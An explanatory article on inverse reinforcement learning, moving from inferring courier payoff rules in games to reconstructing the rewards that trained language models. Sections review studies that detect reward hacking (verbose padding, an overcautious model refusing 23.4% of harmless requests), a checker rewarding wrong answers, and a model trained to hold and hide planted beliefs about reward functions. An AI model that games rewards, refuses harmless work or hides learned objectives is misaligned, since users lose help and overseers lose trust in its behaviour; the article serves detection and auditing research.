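*DIML* (differentiable inverse mechanism learning; An and Du, preprint, January 2026) doesn't assume that the payoff rule has a known formula or that the agents have reached equilibrium. It relies on the period when agents are still adjusting to one another, because the inspector can then see how each courier responds to many combinations of choices. Once the couriers have settled, she may see the same combination every evening.

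A neural network stands for the payoff rule. It takes everyone's choices as input and returns a payment for each agent. The learner fits it by repeating these steps:

1. For each evening and each courier, the learner computes what the network would have paid him in each area, keeping the other couriers where they actually were.
2. It updates a score Q for each area, using Q_new = (1 − α)Q_old + α × payoff, where α is how quickly the courier learns.
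3. It converts the scores into probabilities for his next choice, proportional to exp(βQ), and can mix in a small share of purely random choices.
4. It adjusts the network to make the choices he actually made more probable.

The last step works backwards through the whole history, because a payment on Monday still affects a courier's scores on Friday.

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 2 and both of a courier's scores start at zero. Another courier is in the centre on Monday and Tuesday. According to the current network, our courier would earn 1 in the centre and 3 in the suburbs on each of those days. After Monday his scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so the learner predicts that he will choose the suburbs on Tuesday with a probability of 69%. After Tuesday the scores are 0.36 and 1.08, and the probability for Wednesday is 81%. If he chooses the suburbs on both Tuesday and Wednesday, the probability of his choices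 under this network is 56%. Under a network with the two payments reversed, it is only 6%.

The zero table no longer fits everything, because it predicts that he will choose at random every evening.

This model assumes that a courier who worked in the centre also learns what he would have earned in the suburbs. That is plausible if the couriers compare their earnings, but less so if each sees only his own. An and Du allow other learning rules, as long as those rules also use the payoffs of actions not taken.

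### What the choices identify

An and Du prove what can be learned from a simpler agent, one who responds directly to the others' choices without keeping a running score. Fix what the others do, and let u(a) be the agent's payoff from action a. He is Boltzmann-rational, or follows what economists call a *logit* rule, so he chooses a with probability

p(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(a′))

where the sum is over all his actions. Dividing the probabilities of two actions a and b cancels the sum:

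p(a)/p(b) = exp(β(u(a) − u(b)))

Taking logarithms gives

u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) × ln(p(a)/p(b))

The right-hand side contains only β and probabilities that the observer can estimate, so she can identify every difference between the agent's payoffs if she knows β. Adding the same amount to all his payoffs doesn't change these differences, so she learns the payoff rule only up to strategic equivalence.

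Suppose a courier chooses the centre 73% of the time and the suburbs 27% of the time. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, the centre is worth about 1 more to him if β, the strength of his response to pay, is 1, but only about 0.5 more if β is 2. His choices alone therefore don't show whether the difference in pay is large or he responds strongly to a small one.

The difference matters if the inspector wants to predict the effect of a bonus. If the platform adds 0.5 to the pay in the suburbs, the share of evenings he spends there will rise from 27% to 38% if β is 1, but to 50% if β is 2. She could therefore work out β by observing his response to a bonus of known size.

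This problem remains even if we assume a formula for the payoffs. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) models pairs of drivers who meet at a junction without signals and respond to each other's last action by the same logit rule. Each driver's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Only the product of these weights and the driver's β appears in the formula for his choices, so the scale is still unknown.

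The proof doesn't directly cover the agents in DIML, whose choices depend on everything they have experienced so far. If the inspector knew α and a courier's exact probabilities each evening, she could still work out the differences in his pay. In the earlier example, the difference between his scores after Monday is 0.4, and dividing by α gives the true difference in pay, 2. But she sees only one choice per evening, not the probabilities, so she needs a great many observations. The formula also applies to only one combination of the others' choices at a time. If a courier's colleagues are never all in the suburbs on the same evening, she can't learn from his choices how his pay in the two areas would differ if they were.

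### The four experiments

An and Du tested DIML on simulated agents that followed the learning rule above. In two of the experiments, the true payoff rule was a neural network with random weights.

| Payoff rule | Agents | Actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Random neural network | 4 | 5 |
| Congestion charges, with popular actions costing more | 3 | 7 |
| Contributions to a public good, with diminishing returns | 3 | 7 |
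| Random neural network that depends only on an agent's own action and how many agents chose each action | 40 to 300 | 10 to 40 |

They compared DIML with three alternatives. The first replaced the neural network with a table with a separate entry for every combination of actions. Such a table is impossible in the largest games, since 40 agents with 10 actions each have 10⁴⁰ combinations. The second used the correct formula for the congestion charges or the public good and estimated only its parameters. The third was DIML with a wrong assumption about how the agents learn, such as a wrong β.

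An and Du measured success in two ways. The first, the *payoff-difference error*, is the average squared error in the estimated differences between an agent's payoffs. For the second, they changed the agents' α, β and share of random choices, simulated the agents under both the true and the inferred payoff rule, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting behaviour. An inferred rule that only reproduces the original choices could produce a large divergence.

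In the learning curves for the random neural network with four agents, DIML had the lowest error on both measures. The table improved at first but levelled off at a higher error, perhaps because it has to learn each of its 625 combinations separately. The version with the wrong learning rule got worse as training continued, especially at predicting the behaviour of the changed agents.

With congestion charges and public goods, the correct formula did best, with a payoff-difference error close to zero, so the inspector should use the form of the payoff rule if she knows it. DIML came fairly close without knowing the formula and consistently did better than the version with the wrong learning rule.

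In the largest games, the payoff-difference error remained very small however many agents there were, but the divergence in behaviour grew with their number. An and Du attribute this growth to the increasing complexity of the agents' joint behaviour rather than to errors in the payoffs.

These experiments suit DIML well. In two of them, both the true payoff rule and the candidate were neural networks, and the main version of DIML also had the right learning rule. For each agent, the payoff-difference error was computed only on combinations of the others' choices that arose in simulated play, so it is little evidence of DIML's accuracy on the remaining combinations. An and Du also kept the payoff rule fixed. If a real platform changed its rule halfway through, DIML could wrongly attribute the change to the agents' learning.

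### How much depends on the learning rule

Given the 73% example, some of the failure with the wrong learning rule is expected. A wrong β alone distorts only the scale of the payoffs, but both of An and Du's measures count that as error. An inspector could tolerate this error if she only wanted to know which area has the higher payoff, but not if she wanted to estimate how much higher it is.

An observer can avoid specifying the learning rule by assuming only that agents have low regret. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov et al., 2015) does this for advertisers' bids, and *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) does it for pricing algorithms. The second paper estimates the distribution of sellers' costs in an online marketplace for used smartphones and finds lower markups there than on centralised platforms. The low-regret assumption is less likely to be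 wrong than DIML's, but it puts fewer limits on how an agent moves from one choice to the next, so these methods make less use of the learning period.

Human data suggest that the choice of behavioural model matters outside simulations too. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) used records from 108 sessions in which people played simple games for 200 rounds. Each game had two players with two actions each, and therefore eight payoffs, all between 0 and 22. Noti hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from the players' choices and the other payoffs.

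| Assumed behaviour | Root mean squared error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret: people are more likely to choose what gives them lower regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| People respond to a sample of the other player's past actions | 2.39 | 85% |
| People compare samples of what each action has paid | 2.59 | 85% |
| People move towards what would have paid more, and count losses twice | 2.81 | 82% |
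| Logit choice, as in the identification proof | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Quantal regret, which Nisan and Noti introduced in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), avoided large errors, but its estimates were less often very close to the true values. Its advantage over logit choice was not statistically significant. Every alternative did significantly better than Nash equilibrium.

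The inspector's task is much harder than this one, because here seven of the eight payoffs are known, which fixes the scale of the game. The logit method also used a β of 1.05, the value earlier researchers had found to best fit these same games when all the payoffs were known. Even with this help, about one in six of the method's estimates was off by more than 3.

### Tastes and payments

So far we have assumed that the couriers care only about what the platform pays them. Suppose a courier also has tastes of his own. He may dislike the traffic in the centre or live in the suburbs. He then acts on the sum

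payoff = payment + taste

and his choices can reveal only differences in this sum. If he chooses the centre 73% of the time and β is 1, all of these explanations fit:

| Extra pay in the centre | Taste for the centre | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the platform pays more in the suburbs. DIML would still infer that the platform pays 1 more in the centre, because it attributes every difference to the payoff rule. An and Du criticise inverse reinforcement learning with several agents for confusing agents' preferences with the payments they receive, but their own method can make the opposite mistake by attributing the effects of preferences to the payoff rule.

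The inspector can draw a limited conclusion if she assumes that the courier's taste doesn't depend on where the others go. Suppose he chooses the centre 73% of the time when another courier is in the suburbs, but only 50% of the time when that courier is also in the centre. The centre's total advantage falls from 1 to 0. His taste is the same in both cases, so the platform's pay for the centre, relative to the suburbs, must be 1 lower when the other courier is there too. The assumption fails if he dislikes having a rival nearby.

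She can completely separate the courier's taste from his pay if she also sees his choices under a payment rule she knows. Suppose the platform announces a week of equal pay in both areas, and he chooses the centre 12% of the time. With β = 1, his taste for the centre is ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2. Under the secret rule, his taste and the pay difference added up to 1, so the platform must have paid about 3 more in the centre.

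If she doesn't know β, she needs a second known rule. Suppose that in another week the platform openly pays 1 more in the centre, and he goes there 27% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of his time in the centre to his time elsewhere rises from −2 to −1. One extra unit of pay therefore raises it by 1, so β is 1.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies this kind of data for a single person. In each task, such as parking a car, her behaviour reflects the sum of a known task reward and her own reward, which includes her concern for safety. Her own reward stays the same across tasks, while the task rewards and environments can differ.

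A bonus of known size on top of the secret rule reveals β, but it changes the total by the same amount in every row of the table, so it doesn't show which row is right. Comparing two couriers paid by the same rule shows how their tastes differ, but not whether both of them dislike the centre. Payslips would show directly which row is right if they covered both areas on evenings when the other couriers made the same choices.

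## Reconstructing the reward that trained a language model

Developers often finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, a reward function scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If developers trained the reward function on people's judgements, the method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). An outside investigator rarely sees the reward function, but may want to know, for example, whether it favoured long answers over correct ones.

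If she also has the model from before this stage, she is better off than the labour inspector because she can compare the two models. The earlier model already preferred some answers to others, much as a courier had his own tastes, and the comparison separates those preferences from the effect of the reward.

### What the two models reveal together

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, which prevents extreme changes. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the same probability for the tuned model. For each prompt, training then tries to maximise

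Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where both sums are over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models. (This β works in the opposite direction from the one in the Boltzmann formula. The larger it is, the less the model responds to the reward.)

Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from answer b to answer a. Per unit of probability, the average reward rises by r(x,a) − r(x,b), and the penalty rises by

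β × [ln(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − ln(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))]

At the optimum no such move helps, so these two amounts are equal. Since this is true for every pair of answers,

r(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt.

For example, suppose training raises the probability of answer a from 10% to 20% and lowers that of answer b from 10% to 5%. The log ratios are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 0.5 = −0.69, so a's reward is about 1.39β higher than b's. If the investigator doesn't know β, she learns the rewards only up to scale. She can't learn c(x), for the same reason that constants drop out of payoffs in games. So she can compare two answers to the same cooking question, but she can't tell whether the reward function scored cooking answers higher than legal ones.

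### When the formula gives the wrong reward

An investigator without the original model knows only that the tuned model gives answer a 20% of the time and answer b 5% of the time. If the original model gave each answer 10% of the time, the reward for a is 1.39β higher than the reward for b. If the original probabilities were 20% for a and 5% for b, the rewards are equal. If they were 40% and 2%, the reward for b is 1.61β higher.

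The investigator might try comparing the tuned model with itself under different prompts. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shows that this comparison mixes the reward with other effects when a developer rewards a model for choosing an answer that the prompt hints at. At the optimum, a reward of R adds R/β to the hinted answer's log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of all other answers. Suppose R/β is 2, adding a hint already raised the log-odds by 1 in the original model, and training also raised them by 0.5 on prompts without a hint. The effect of the hint on the tuned model is then 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, and an investigator who took this to be R/β would overestimate the reward.

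The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped when a was at 14% and b at 7%, she would infer a difference of only 0.69β. This would do little harm if every difference shrank in the same proportion, but that may not happen. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small model trained to replace digits according to rules. An automatic checker gave the same reward to correct answers and to *hacks*, wrong answers that it mistakenly accepted. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the total reward rose but correct answers became rarer. At the optimum, the ratio between two equally rewarded answers would have been the same as before training. An investigator who applied the formula would therefore wrongly conclude that the checker rewarded hacks more than correct answers.

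A real network also can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that training a model to raise the log ratio of one answer can leave the log ratio of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. Across six language models, they compared log ratios with rewards from a separate output layer trained on the same preference data. The log ratios were generally worse at ranking paraphrased or translated answers, but about as good or better on mathematics and code. These models learned from pairs of answers instead of by reinforcement learning, so the problem may be larger or smaller in models tuned with RLHF.

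Log ratios can still reveal rewards for answers that the model almost never gives. In another of their experiments, a model had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log ratios identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but it never generated a valid route itself, so an investigator who only read its answers would have missed this ability.

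### Learning a reward from samples

An investigator may be able to collect answers from both models but not see their probabilities. Suppose she draws one answer from each, gets a and b, and forgets which model gave which. The probability that the tuned model gave a and the original gave b is 20% × 10% = 2%, and the probability of the reverse is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. The first is four times as likely, and the natural log of that ratio, ln 4 ≈ 1.39, is the difference in reward between a and b divided by β.

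*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to play this guessing game. For each prompt, the network scores one answer from the tuned model and four from the original, and it learns to score the tuned model's answer highest. It guesses best when it scores answer a 1.39 higher than answer b. The trained network is a separate reward function that can score any text, although the samples provide no direct evidence about answers too rare to appear in them.

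Beigi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B that they had tuned with five known reward functions. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. They claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but only one of the five reached that. Given two answers, the two rewards scored the same one higher 84% to 88% of the time.

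They also retrained the original model on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two performed almost equally well. This is weaker evidence for the reconstructed rewards than it seems, because direct preference optimisation, which can imitate the tuned model without building a separate reward function, did slightly better, at 49.6% compared with an average of 48.1% for the reconstructed rewards.

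### Breaking the reward into readable parts

The network computes its final score as a weighted sum of many internal numbers, which have no obvious meaning on their own. Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature adds or subtracts reward in proportion to how active it is. An answer's score can then be broken down into a short list of contributions, perhaps +0.9 for restating the question and −0.4 for an insult. To label each feature, they give GPT-4o the passages that activate it most and have it summarise what they share.

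They mainly aim to find *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. They collect answers that they know are hacks and flag each feature that adds reward to these answers and whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, they would flag a feature that normally adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked answers, because 0.9 is three standard deviations above normal.

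In a model with a bias towards long answers, they flagged 22 features, grouped as verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model, they flagged 19 features related to refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The flagged part of the reward scored a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. The original reward and simple rules, such as measuring length, did so 58% to 79% of the time.

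Retraining the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused about 90% of harmful ones. This is a useful repair, but penalising refusal phrases would probably reduce refusals even if the original reward had never favoured them. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers, so it helps much less with a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

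### Two studies of toxic language

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues applied IRL to tuned language models before Beigi and colleagues did. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), they used a known reward to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then added a linear layer to the original model's internal representation of each answer, and adjusted the layer until it scored the tuned model's answers higher than the original's.

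The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the true reward. These figures therefore measure how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the true reward. In a preliminary demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used only the tuned model's non-toxic outputs and the original model's toxic ones, a selection that already gave the learner information about what the reward measured.

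Each of the 60 rounds of training produced a different reward function. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly gave high rewards to harmless sentences while others mainly penalised toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as an advantage because it shows a range of objectives that fit.

Retraining with a recovered reward worked about as well as training with the true one. For the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% for the true reward. The second result is weak evidence, because even the true reward barely reduced that model's toxicity.

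In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) developed this approach into *failure-aware IRL*. They tuned four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, with one answer from the tuned model and one from the original. A pair counts as a failure if the learner scores the original's answer higher or scores the two almost equally. A second reward term is trained only on failures and has to meet a stricter standard, such as a larger gap between the scores.

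Patel and colleagues prove that these extra constraints shrink the feasible set. But false constraints would shrink it too, and some of these are likely to be false. In the guessing game, the tuned model gave the worse answer in one out of every five pairs that contained a and b. The frequency of these reversed pairs shows how large the difference in reward is, but failure-aware IRL treats them as errors to correct. If a learner counted each reversed pair twice, it would infer a difference of 0.69β instead of 1.39β. The method lowers the extra weight as training continues, which should limit the distortion.

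Their results for Pythia-410M are consistent with this concern. F1 and AUC measure how well a reward distinguishes preferred answers from the others, and higher is better. STARC measures a reward's distance from the true reward. It is 0 if the two match apart from scale and a constant, and 2 if they are opposites.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
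| Failure-aware, using the learner's own scores to find failures | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels to find failures | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The version without labels was best at classifying answers but was further from the true reward than ordinary IRL. Patel and colleagues write that this label-free version came closest, which contradicts their own table. The version that actually came closest used toxicity labels, which an investigator would use only if she already suspected that the reward concerned toxicity.

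The recovered rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on a failure-aware reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

### Finding the topics that training changed

An investigator who doesn't know what to look for could start with a simpler comparison. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the original and tuned models on ordinary web text, record which *tokens* (words or parts of words) the tuned model favours more at each position, and list the ones that come up most often. A model that has learned about baking may favour "cake" slightly even in a text about something else.

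They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward functions prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The list included tokens related to at least a third of the 52, among them "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Some beliefs showed up only on particular kinds of text. For instance, colour words appeared for Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

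The tokens reveal topics but not a reward function. "Kotlin" was on the list because the model believed that reward functions penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code, but the token alone doesn't show whether the model expected a penalty or a bonus.

### Fitting a formula for politeness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, avoid the problem of unreadable rewards by fixing the formula in advance. They borrow a model of polite speech from cognitive science. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it one to five stars, and the language model picks one of eight phrases for the speaker to say. The formula assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with the utility

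ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation

Information is the log probability that the listener infers the right number of stars. Kindness is the number of stars the listener infers on average. Presentation measures how well the phrase makes the speaker appear to have a chosen balance φ between information and kindness, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind.

Suppose the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the listener thinks there is an 80% chance of one star and a 20% chance of two. After "not amazing", one, two, three and four stars seem equally likely. "Terrible" scores 1.16 higher on information, and "not amazing" scores 1.3 higher on kindness. Leaving presentation aside, a speaker will tend to choose "not amazing" if ω_soc is more than about 90% of ω_inf.

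The fitted weights are easy to interpret. In older models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a small amount of reasoning before answering raised φ by 0.23, so their answers signaled a higher priority on being informative. Instructions to be kind or informative changed the models' fitted weights more than they changed people's. Murthy and colleagues also followed eight training runs of Qwen and Llama models. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to affect them more than the feedback data did.

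But the formula can't represent any motive beyond its three goals. If a developer had trained a model to promote a bakery, the model would praise the bakery's bad cakes, and the fitted weights would probably make it look kind. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that these three goals may not be the ones that best describe language models. The fit was also loose, with an average squared error of 0.03 on new choices, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. And in one version of the task, the question was what the speaker would most likely say, so the answers may partly reflect what the model expects people to say.

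### Training reward, summary of behaviour and goal

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model using customers' clicks on "solved" as the *training reward*. If the model starts to write more confident answers, an investigator might reconstruct a reward that favours confidence. This reconstructed reward is a *summary of behaviour*, and it matches the training reward only if the assumptions used to reconstruct it are true. The model might represent a *goal*, such as getting clicks or solving customers' problems, and choose its answers to achieve it, or it might just have learned a habit of sounding confident.

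Researchers can reconstruct a reward from the log ratios between any two language models' output probabilities, even if a developer trained the second model to copy recipes, with no reward involved. A reconstructed reward is therefore not in itself evidence that the second model is pursuing anything.

| Study | What it estimated | What it checked this against |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | A reward that summarises how outputs changed | Toxicity labels and the known training reward |
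| Patel and colleagues | A reward that summarises how outputs changed | Toxicity labels and the known training reward |
| Beigi and colleagues | A reward that summarises how outputs changed | The known training reward and known hacks |
| Kocher and colleagues | Tokens that became more likely | Beliefs that other researchers had planted |
| Murthy and colleagues | Weights that summarise choices of phrase | New choices by the same models |

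None of these studies directly measured a goal inside the model, although Beigi and colleagues describe their method as recovering the objective that a model has "actually internalized". They apply their autoencoder to the separate reward network, not the language model. Joselowitz and colleagues use the internal representations of the original language model, before it was tuned. Their results show that these representations contain information about toxicity, but don't show that the tuned model has a goal of avoiding it.

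The same reward function can also summarise behaviour in one setting and train a model in another. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) infers a reward with named features from answers that people wrote, then uses it to train a language model. The reward summarises those people's behaviour, but the trained model may pursue something else.

To look for a goal in the customer-service model, the investigator could tell it that clicks no longer count. If it then became less confident, that would suggest it had been trying to get clicks, though it might only be reacting to the unusual instruction. She could also look for a part of the network that represents the click, change that part, and see whether the model's answers differ.
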